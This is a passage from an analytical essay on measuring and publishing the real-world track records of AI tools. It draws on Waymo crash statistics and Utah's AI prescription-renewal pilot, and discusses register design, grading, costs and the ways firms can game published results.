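| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

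By these figures, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its mileage is almost equal to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Zipper reports that by January 2026, when Waymo had driven about 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes but were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to him that this is a higher rate per mile than the American average of about one death every 80 million miles. But two crashes in 127 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere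 from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million, a range that includes the national average of about 1.25. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death in the national figures, but each car's owner would record a fatal crash.

A fleet that has had two fatal crashes would need to drive about 500 million miles without a third to show that it was better than that average. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, and more recently lowered that to a billion, according to Zipper and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

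In the meantime, researchers can count less severe events that share some of the same causes. Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but doesn't prove there will be fewer. Researchers can also test a system in simulation. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in place of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% in place of the other driver. A clinic could likewise count renewals that went through without a recent kidney test, and test the tool on reconstructed cases of patients who came to harm.

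### The dispute over the human baseline

A crash rate means little without something to compare it with. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that dividing crashes by miles is not enough to make a comparison fair, because the result also depends on where the cars drove, in what conditions, and how the researchers built the benchmark for human drivers.

Robotaxi companies and human drivers report different sets of crashes. The companies have had to report very minor contacts, while people leave about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage crashes unreported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

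Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. They read the reports on each robotaxi incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. The answer was yes for only 22% of the incidents. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

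These results agree well with Waymo's overall, but the human baselines can differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's page gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. They didn't correct for unreported crashes and counted the whole urban area, which probably explains much of the gap. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes there is 90% by its own method and 76% by theirs. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, they found an advantage of only 35%.

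Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the stricter comparison hardly changed the result.

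Professional drivers might be harder to beat. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. They later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The evidence was weak anyway because it included only three Waymo crashes, so the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still calls for a comparison with professional drivers, which seems reasonable for a taxi service. Waymo says that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed for one.

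There are other reasons not to take the percentages too literally. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Most of the miles were driven in places with good driving conditions, and Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. Other companies publish too little about their mileage for anyone to calculate comparable rates, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that the industry has no common measure. Waymo's record is therefore no evidence that a competitor's car is safe.

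The record supports Waymo's case for pooling data across its software releases. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers had. After 271.3 million miles and many updates, the figure is 82%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the methods changed, but a series of bad updates would probably have shown up in the later one.

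### When 200 cases count as fewer

The arithmetic so far applies only if each case is a separate test. A tool that misreads the dosing rules for one drug will probably make the same mistake with every patient on that drug, so twenty renewals of that drug provide little more evidence than one.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if mistakes within a group are unrelated and 1 if the tool always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. When the cases come in groups of *m*,

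effective number of cases = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Suppose the 200 renewals cover ten drugs, with 20 patients on each. The last column shows roughly how high the error rate could still be if all 200 were right.

| Correlation within each drug | Effective number of cases | 95% upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a weak correlation removes about two-thirds of the evidence. If the 200 charts count as only 69 independent ones, the estimates for the clinic's two products become 87.2% for the laboratory's assistant and 93.1% for the small firm's tool, so the tool still ranks higher. The correlation does much more to weaken a claim that the tool makes almost no mistakes.

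Reviewers can recover some of the loss by spreading their sample across more drugs. With 40 drugs and five patients on each, a correlation of 0.1 leaves 143 effective cases instead of 69. They would then need to weight the results by how often doctors prescribe each drug, so that rare drugs did not distort the overall rate. Mistakes may also cluster by clinic, by language or by the format of the patient's records.

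Cars that run the same software can all fail together, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and blocked major intersections, Zipper reports. The same month, the company issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The cars had driven a hundred million miles with working traffic lights, but that experience prepared them poorly for the power cut. Although many cars stopped that evening, researchers learned how they behaved in only one power cut.

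Something similar could happen at the clinic if a blood-testing laboratory changed the units in which it reports kidney function. The tool might then misread every new result. Reviewers who had checked 3,000 earlier renewals could not have found this fault, because all of those renewals used the old units.

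## What publishing a record during deployment would take

The clinic's reviewers checked a single batch of 200 renewals. If they had kept checking a few dozen a week, they would probably have noticed a problem soon after the blood-testing laboratory changed its units, because the tool would have begun to misread every new kidney test. Checking a tool while it is in use also builds a larger record, and publishing the results lets other clinics use them. Those clinics have never met the reviewers, so the record has to contain everything needed to judge it.

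### Which decisions to count

Each entry in the record should cover one version of the tool and list the model, instructions, connected databases and settings that make it up. Otherwise a buyer cannot tell whether the results came from the version on sale. The small firm may need the laboratory that supplies its model to warn it of changes.

The domain should match the job the buyer wants done. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the study and nobody independent reviewed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*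 (2026). Even if the figures are right, urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions. A doctor renewing a prescription has to find out whether anything has changed since a colleague wrote it, rather than work out what is wrong with the patient.

A domain can also be too broad for a single error rate. The medicines that Doctronic's system may renew include vitamin C, melatonin and fluoride, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. If most patients renewed vitamins, a tool could score well overall while doing badly on blood thinners. The record should therefore give separate results for each group of medicines.

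The record should count every request, including those the tool refused, passed to a doctor or never finished. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a prescription renewal. The tool renews 500 prescriptions, 10 of them wrongly, and passes 400 requests to a doctor. The other 100 patients give up. The tool's error rate is 2% of renewals or 1% of requests, but a clinic also needs to know that the tool completed only half of the requests and that some of the patients who gave up may have gone without tablets.

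Reviewers rarely have time to grade every case, so they need a random sample. Someone other than the firm should draw it from the complete log after the tool has made its decisions, such as a register, an independent organisation that collects and publishes results for many products. The register can take extra cases from small, risky groups if it corrects for them in the overall rate. If 5% of patients take blood thinners, an ordinary sample of 1,500 would include about 75 of them, and if reviewers found no errors in those cases, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 4%. With 300 such patients, also with no errors, the limit would be 1%.

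### How to grade them

A doctor can judge a renewal within days, but harm to the patient may not appear for months. An entry can report the doctors' verdicts first and add the patients' outcomes later, along with the number of patients with unknown outcomes. Suppose a clinic follows up 1,000 patients, traces 900 of them and finds that 9 suffered serious harm. The rate among those it traced is 1.0%. For all 1,000, it could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the missing patients suffered serious harm, to 10.9%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, but patients who end up in hospital may be among the hardest to trace.

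The graders should have no financial tie to the firm, and they should not know whether the tool or a doctor made each decision. The register can conceal this by mixing in some ordinary doctors' decisions in the same format, which also provides a human error rate for comparison. A second grader should mark some of the cases without seeing the first grader's verdict, to measure how often doctors disagree with one another. If they disagree about one renewal in ten, no tool can agree with all of them on those renewals.

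Graders should also sort mistakes by severity, using categories fixed in advance. Renewing a vitamin unnecessarily is much less serious than missing a dangerous combination of drugs, and the clinic needs to know how serious the mistakes are to decide how much to check. Every rate should come with its 95% interval, so that readers can see how much chance might have affected it.

Some tools also state how confident they are in each answer. If those statements are accurate, the clinic can check only the doubtful cases. Scorers can test them with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each case, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the stated probability that it was right, then squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

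Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0. Suppose three tools each get nine renewals out of ten right.

| Confidence the tool states | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 10 | 0.090 |
| 99% every time | (9 × 0.01² + 0.99²) ÷ 10 | 0.098 |
| 99% for the nine right answers, 20% for the wrong one | (9 × 0.01² + 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.004 |

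All three tools are equally accurate, but only the last one shows the doctor which renewal to check. The tool that always reports 99% confidence scores slightly worse than the one that always reports 90%, because it is overconfident. The score also depends on how often the tool is right, so an entry should show, next to the tool's score, the score it would have received by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence.

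### Updates, costs and privacy

When the firm updates its tool, the register should close the old entry and open a new one. The old entry should stay public, with the new version's results on the old charts, so that buyers can decide how much of the earlier record still applies.

Grading 1,500 cases at 10 minutes each takes 250 hours, which costs $30,000 if doctors are paid $120 an hour. Grading 300 of those cases a second time adds $6,000, and mixing in 300 decisions by ordinary doctors adds another $6,000. The total of $42,000 is a lot for one clinic choosing a tool, but 100 clinics sharing the cost would pay only $420 each. A firm that released a new version every three months would need $168,000 a year to review every version in full.

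That cost also has to be small compared with the price of the service. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). At the rates above, a doctor's review costs $20, five times the fee, so the company could not keep paying doctors to review every renewal. Reviewing 5% to 10% of them would cost an average of $1 to $2 per renewal.

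Graders hired by the firm may worry that harsh verdicts will lose them work. It would be better for the firm to pay a fixed fee to the register, which would choose and pay the graders. Clinics and insurers could contribute, since they benefit from the results. Without such help, the cost would fall hardest on small firms, which have the most to gain from a good record because they are little known.

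Graders have to read patients' charts, but the public needs only totals. The register can remove names and let graders read the charts inside the clinic's own computer system. If an entry shows that the tool made a mistake with one of the two patients in a rural town who take a certain drug, neighbours may be able to guess who it was. The register should combine groups this small with larger ones before publishing.

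### A sample entry

This invented entry shows what the small firm's record might look like after three months of use.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Renewals tool 4.2, in use from 1 March to 31 May; model, instructions and data sources listed |
| Domain | Renewing blood-pressure medicines for adults at 12 clinics, excluding pregnant patients |
| All requests | 12,000: 8,400 recommended for renewal, 2,400 passed to a doctor, 300 refused, 900 unfinished |
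| Sample | 1,500 of the 11,100 finished requests, drawn at random by the register |
| Graders | Doctors with no tie to the firm, who did not know the source of each decision; on 300 cases marked twice, they agreed 93% of the time |
| Wrong renewals | 23 of 1,135 (2.0%; 95% interval 1.3% to 3.0%) |
| Severity | 15 minor, 6 moderate, 2 serious |
| Wrong renewals by age | Under 65: 9 of 725 (1.2%; 0.6% to 2.3%). 65 and over: 14 of 410 (3.4%; 1.9% to 5.7%) |
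| Needless referrals and refusals | 73 of 365 (20%; 16% to 24%) |
| Ordinary doctors' wrong renewals | 9 of 300 (3.0%; 1.4% to 5.6%) |
| Brier score for renewals | 0.017 (always stating the average accuracy would score 0.020) |
| Outcomes after six months | Known for 410 of 1,135 patients; the rest due by 30 November |
| Update | Version 4.3 replaced this version on 1 June; see new entry |
| Funding | $42,000 from the firm's fee; the register chose the graders |

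Given the clinic's costs, checking is worthwhile when more than 1% of renewals are wrong. A clinic using this version should therefore have checked older patients' renewals, where even the low end of the interval is 1.9%. For younger patients, the evidence is too weak to tell whether checking is worthwhile. The tool may be better than ordinary doctors, but the two intervals overlap too much to tell from this entry.

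### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is an attempt to build such a record while a system is in use. A patient uploads proof of identity, and the AI looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor.

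Published accounts disagree about how much physicians must review. Nonalgorithmic describes a first phase of 250 requests in each group of medicines. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives a similar figure but describes the AI as working alone after that. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company samples 10% of cases in the second phase. The agreement, signed in October 2025, counts patients rather than requests, across all medicines together.

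| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The difference matters for safety. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require physicians to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The director of Utah's AI office can amend the plan in writing, which may explain some of the confusion.

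The agreement also doesn't set how often physicians must agree with the AI before it moves to the next phase, though it lists this rate as a benchmark. Utah was stricter with Legion, another company in the program. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Even these thresholds leave some doubt about the true rate of disagreement. A system could pass the first with four disagreements, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 3.6%, and the second with nine, which is consistent with one as high as 1.6%.

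#### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the AI. If a recommendation counts as correct when either physician accepted it, the AI was correct 97% of the time. When the AI passed a case to a doctor instead, reviewers thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

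The table converts these percentages into numbers for every 1,000 cases.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Right to pass it on | 193 |
| | Too cautious | 87 |

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called the review "very reasonable", and little in these figures is alarming. But a second physician looked at a recommendation only when the first had rejected it, so the second review could raise the 97% figure but not lower it.

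We can estimate what a fairer procedure would have found. The first physician objected to 9% of the recommendations, and both physicians objected to 3%. If the two were equally strict, the second would also have objected to 9%, including 6% that the first had accepted. Both physicians would then have accepted only 100 − 3 − 6 − 6 = 85% of the recommendations. So the same data support a figure of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a correct recommendation needs the approval of both physicians, the first alone, or at least one of them.

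The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. On the same assumption, two physicians would agree on 88% of the recommendations (both accepting 85% and both rejecting 3%), compared with 91% agreement between one physician and the AI. So some of the objections probably reflect ordinary differences between doctors. But the physicians may also have been reluctant to overrule a recommendation already in front of them.

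Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but gives no number. Nonalgorithmic later counted fewer than 600 completed requests by September, which suggests no more than about 330 in the first five months if the pace was even. If there were 250 cases, 180 of them would be recommended renewals, and the 95% interval would be 86% to 95% for the first physician's agreement and 94% to 99% for the more generous figure. On this estimate, Doctronic's system could have met Legion's first pass mark only on the more generous figure, and even then only with some luck.

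Nonalgorithmic's 13 renewals, in which both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds, can be treated the same way. If they came from 600 cases, the rate is 2.2%, with an interval from 1.2% to 3.7%. If they came from fewer cases, the rate is higher. If the physicians were right, even the most favourable total leaves the rate above the clinic's 1% threshold.

#### Who graded, and on what information

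The graders in the published results were Doctronic's own physicians and knew they were reviewing their company's AI. They also relied on the information the AI had collected to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the AI did not ask the right question, the physician might approve the renewal too, and it would count as a success in the record.

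The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, raised this problem at a May meeting, saying that the AI's interpretation can be only as good as the information it gets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already considered making the pilot depend on access to patients' existing health records, which is the subject of its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office's slides for the board list better access to records among the changes to the pilot.

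Doctronic rated the severity of disagreements on a published scale. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, all the cases the company reported in the first months fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious incidents. Outside testers found that someone deliberately trying to misuse the system might succeed, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any injury it becomes aware of but not to follow up every patient, so an injured patient treated at an unrelated hospital might never appear in the record.

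The agreement requires monthly figures on accepted and denied requests, physicians' agreement and complaints, but has no rule for restarting the count after an update. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found so many referrals overcautious. That may well help patients, but it would create a new version. The 97% would be a poor guide to how often that version is right, because the extra approvals would come from cases that the old version would have referred as doubtful. TechTarget reports a more general warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

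#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers complained that they had learned of the program only after it was live, and argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a medicine that no longer works. Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months, and said blood thinners were a particular danger. The American College of Physicians also opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

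The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data with them and said the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The reply is persuasive about the first phase, but the safety it describes comes from the physicians who check the AI. It gives little reason to think the AI would be safe without them, which the later phases are meant to test.

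The board adopted its letter in May and voted to meet the AI office about how to regulate such pilots. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, removed some medicines from the list and started an outside review. Mello is now a member of its advisory group on healthcare AI.

Utah's program grew before anyone independent had finished checking its first record. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the program also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. In November, Nonalgorithmic found that the state was still reviewing Doctronic's figures with the help of its ten volunteers.

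### A registry for radiology

Utah's record is expensive to produce because a physician has to review every case. Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry of AI tools that read medical scans, uses a cheaper source of ground truth, the radiologist's written report. Participating hospitals and practices send the registry this report along with the tool's findings and details such as the type of scanner and the patient's age. The registry then compares the tool's findings with the report.

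Radiologists write these reports anyway, so the registry can cover every scan without paying anyone to grade it. It can also show whether a tool does worse with a certain scanner or begins to decline after an update. Participating sites can compare results, which helps each one tell a fault in the tool from a problem with its own equipment.

But a radiologist's report can be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed and the tool and the radiologist miss the same five, the registry would count those five as agreements. Many radiologists also see the tool's finding before they write their reports, so they may repeat its mistakes. Follow-up scans or operations could reveal some of the missed bleeds, and having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's finding would show how much the agreement rate overstates the tool's accuracy.

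Assess-AI gives its results to participating sites. This helps hospitals monitor tools they already own, but a small practice still choosing a tool may be unable to look up the results.

### Model cards and the FDA's request

American rules have come close to requiring parts of a published record. Most hospitals and clinics keep patient charts in software that the federal government certifies. The HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, required makers of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supplied with it. People often call this set of information a model card.

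The 31 items include what the tool is for, which patients it suits, when not to use it, who developed it and how well it performed in tests. Several are close to what the sample entry contains, including who carried out any external testing, how accurate the tool is on local data, and how often the developer updates and rechecks it.

The rule required disclosure but not testing, so a developer could mark the items on outside or local testing as unavailable if nobody had done any. The cards were for users of the software, not the general public. The rule applied to makers of certified health-record software, so it did not cover a general assistant that a doctor opened in a web browser. Even so, a hospital that saw "not available" next to external testing would have learned an important fact about the tool, that its developer had no such testing to report.

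In December 2025, the government proposed dropping the requirement as part of HTI-5, a broader set of changes. It presented these as deregulation that would reduce developers' costs and leave them freer to innovate. The case for dropping the cards is strongest if few doctors read them, since a doctor in the middle of an appointment has no time for 31 items, but a hospital's purchasing committee has more time and needs the information more. Without the rule, the committee would have to ask each supplier separately, and a small clinic has little power to insist on an answer. A shorter card with a few compulsory results would be a better response to the complaint about cost than no card.

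In September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices once they are in use. Its questions covered which measures to use, where the data should come from, what should trigger a closer look and how doctors' use of a device affects its results. Designing a track record involves many of the same choices. The request was neither a rule nor draft guidance, so it created no new duty for manufacturers to monitor their devices or publish the results.

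| | Utah's Doctronic pilot | Assess-AI | HTI-1 model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Renewals of listed medicines | Particular findings on scans | The tool's intended use and patients |
| Cases | All cases at first, later a sample | Scans at participating sites | Whatever the developer tested |
| Ground truth | Physicians' judgement of what the AI collected | Radiologists' reports | Chosen by the developer |
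| Graders | The company's physicians, with outside review later | Radiologists at each site | Developer or an outside party, which the card should name |
| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | Participating sites | Users of the software |

Only Utah has published results for a named product that any clinic can look up, and only Assess-AI regularly uses ground truth from people outside the developer. A scheme that did both would be much more useful to the clinic than either, even before it added severity, intervals or confidence scores.

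### What a general-purpose assistant would need

The small firm's tool does one job, so one entry can describe it. The famous laboratory's assistant answers questions about prescriptions, tax, car repairs and thousands of other subjects, so a single accuracy rate for all of them would be useless to the clinic. The laboratory would need a separate entry for each important domain. Twenty domains with 1,500 cases each would take graders 5,000 hours, or about a month's work for 31 full-time doctors, lawyers and other specialists. Even if the laboratory could easily afford this, it might release its next model before the graders finished.

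Someone would also have to sort conversations by domain before sampling them. A question about whether to take tablets before a long drive belongs partly to medicine and partly to travel, and users often change subject halfway through. If the sorting software misses medical questions asked in slang, the sample will leave out people the assistant may be most likely to misunderstand.

The version is also harder to specify. A clinic that writes its own instructions for the assistant and connects it to patient charts has created a new system that the laboratory's entry describes only roughly. The laboratory could publish results for a standard medical set-up, and the clinic could then test its own version on a smaller sample. If 200 local cases gave a much higher error rate than the published one, the clinic would know that its changes had made the assistant less accurate or that its patients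 differed from those in the laboratory's sample.

The assistant also has less information than Doctronic's system, which can look up a prescription. A person who asks a chatbot about a dose may not mention a kidney disease, and the developer seldom learns whether the person followed the advice. Graders would have to judge whether the answer was sensible given what the user had written, and whether the assistant should have asked for more. A record could include both judgments, since an answer can be reasonable given the information supplied and still be dangerous for the patient.

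Private conversations are harder to make anonymous than prescription records, because people describe their families, jobs and illnesses in their own words. The laboratory could ask users for permission to review their conversations, but those who agreed might not be typical. It could instead pay people to act out realistic cases with known answers, which would protect privacy but show less about what happens in ordinary use. Using both methods would help, as long as the laboratory reported their results separately in the entry.

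No developer could test every subject, so the record should also list the important domains that nobody has tested. A clinic that looked up the assistant would then see that it had not been tested on blood-pressure renewals, and that results from another branch of medicine could not substitute for that test.

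## How a published record can be gamed

A good entry in the register would win customers for the small firm, so the firm has a reason to make its results look better than they are. It could do this without falsifying any cases, because a record also depends on which cases count, which version of the system answers them and who grades the answers.

### Dropping the hard cases

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals. The tool is right on 98% of the 800 easy cases and 70% of the 200 hard ones, such as patients with poor kidney function who take several drugs. It therefore gets 784 + 140 = 924 decisions right, or 92.4%. The firm then changes the settings so the tool passes 150 of the hard cases to a doctor, and the firm leaves those cases out of the record. The tool now gets 784 + 35 = 819 of the remaining 850 right, or 96.4%, although it is no more accurate on easy or hard cases than before.

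The clinic may want the tool to pass hard cases to a doctor. The record misleads only because it omits those cases, and the register can prevent this by counting every request. Reporting results separately for easy and hard cases would also help, since it would show that the tool still gets only 70% of the hard ones right.

But the register's data must show which cases are hard. Suppose the 200 hard cases look alike in that data, and the tool gets 90% right in one half and 50% in the other, where patients described their symptoms confusingly. If the tool refers only the second half, its score on hard cases rises from 70% to 90%. A register that sorts patients by age and diagnosis could not correct for this.

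### What happened when states published surgeons' results

Heart surgeons have had a similar opportunity to improve their published records by choosing which patients to operate on. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice things that aren't in the data.

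*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It used patients' hospital stays and costs in the year before treatment to measure how ill they had been. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to the trend elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so the mix of people getting surgery seems to have changed, rather than the health of the population.

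After the report cards were introduced, the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. Healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was less clear. One benefit was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, where care may have been better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

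Later work complicates this conclusion. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that surgeons and patients were choosing each other, which makes it hard to separate the surgeons' choices from the patients'. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* describes Laurent Glance and colleagues' study of 189 surgeons in New York from 1997 to 1999, which found no evidence that the surgeons with the best results avoided high-risk patients. However, the study included only patients who had surgery, so it could not count anyone whom every surgeon had turned away.

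In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes another survey, in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a risky bypass than an equally risky operation whose results the state did not publish. The review calls such caution the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. Surgeons may not act as they say they do in surveys, but there is good evidence that publication at first changed who got surgery, though it is less certain whether the effect lasted.

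Someone who read only the report cards could have missed the harm, because operating on healthier patients lowers the death rate. Dranove and colleagues found it by studying everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. The register could do the same by following every patient who asked for a renewal, including those the tool turned away.

### Publishing the best of several trials

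Suppose the firm runs ten pilots of 100 renewals each, using a tool that is right 90% of the time. The standard error of each pilot's result is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 points. The best of ten results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true figure:

expected best result ≈ 90% + 1.54 × 3 points = 94.6%

This formula is approximate; an exact calculation gives 94.3%. A single pilot has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more, but the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 45%. By publishing only its best pilot, the firm can inflate its record even if every case in the entry is genuine and every grader is honest.

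| Pilots run | Average best result, 100 cases each | Average best result, 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 91.8% |

Investment companies do something similar when they start several mutual funds in private and later open some of them to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in this private stage beat other funds by 3.5%, after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money when they opened, and then their advantage disappeared. In an example from Darden's *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, a company started about a dozen funds privately and one of them returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its public performance was mediocre.

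Luck may not explain the whole pattern. *Star Creation*, a law review article, says that some companies also subsidise their private funds and stop once the public can invest. An AI firm could likewise give its pilot clinics extra engineers. However, Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies released had done badly in private. Companies seem to have released these because funds of that type attract large investments anyway.

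Evans found that filtering funds by age removed the bias from the data, but leaving out small funds did not. The clinic could likewise ignore the firm's results from before a public starting date. The register could require the firm to announce each pilot in advance and publish all the results. Pooling the ten pilots would give 1,000 cases and a result close to 90%. Since the firm might still run unannounced trials, the register should also score the chosen version again on new cases, where luck in earlier trials will not help it.

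### Serving a different version from the one scored

A firm can save money by earning its published score with a large model and then answering some customers with a smaller, cheaper one. If the large model is right 97% of the time and the small one 90%, sending one request in ten to the small model reduces overall accuracy to 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 90% = 96.3%. A clinic that checked 200 cases would almost certainly not notice the drop.

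In April 2025, Meta listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard that was different from the one it released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the listed model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site, now called Arena, lets developers list a model shortly before its general release only if they confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, according to Arena (2026).

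The problem can be much worse among unofficial resellers, which offer access to famous models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models from three such services, and 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched the style of the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. These results are weak evidence about the developers' own services. But if the small firm bought its model from a reseller, it could publish an honest score and then unknowingly run a much worse model.

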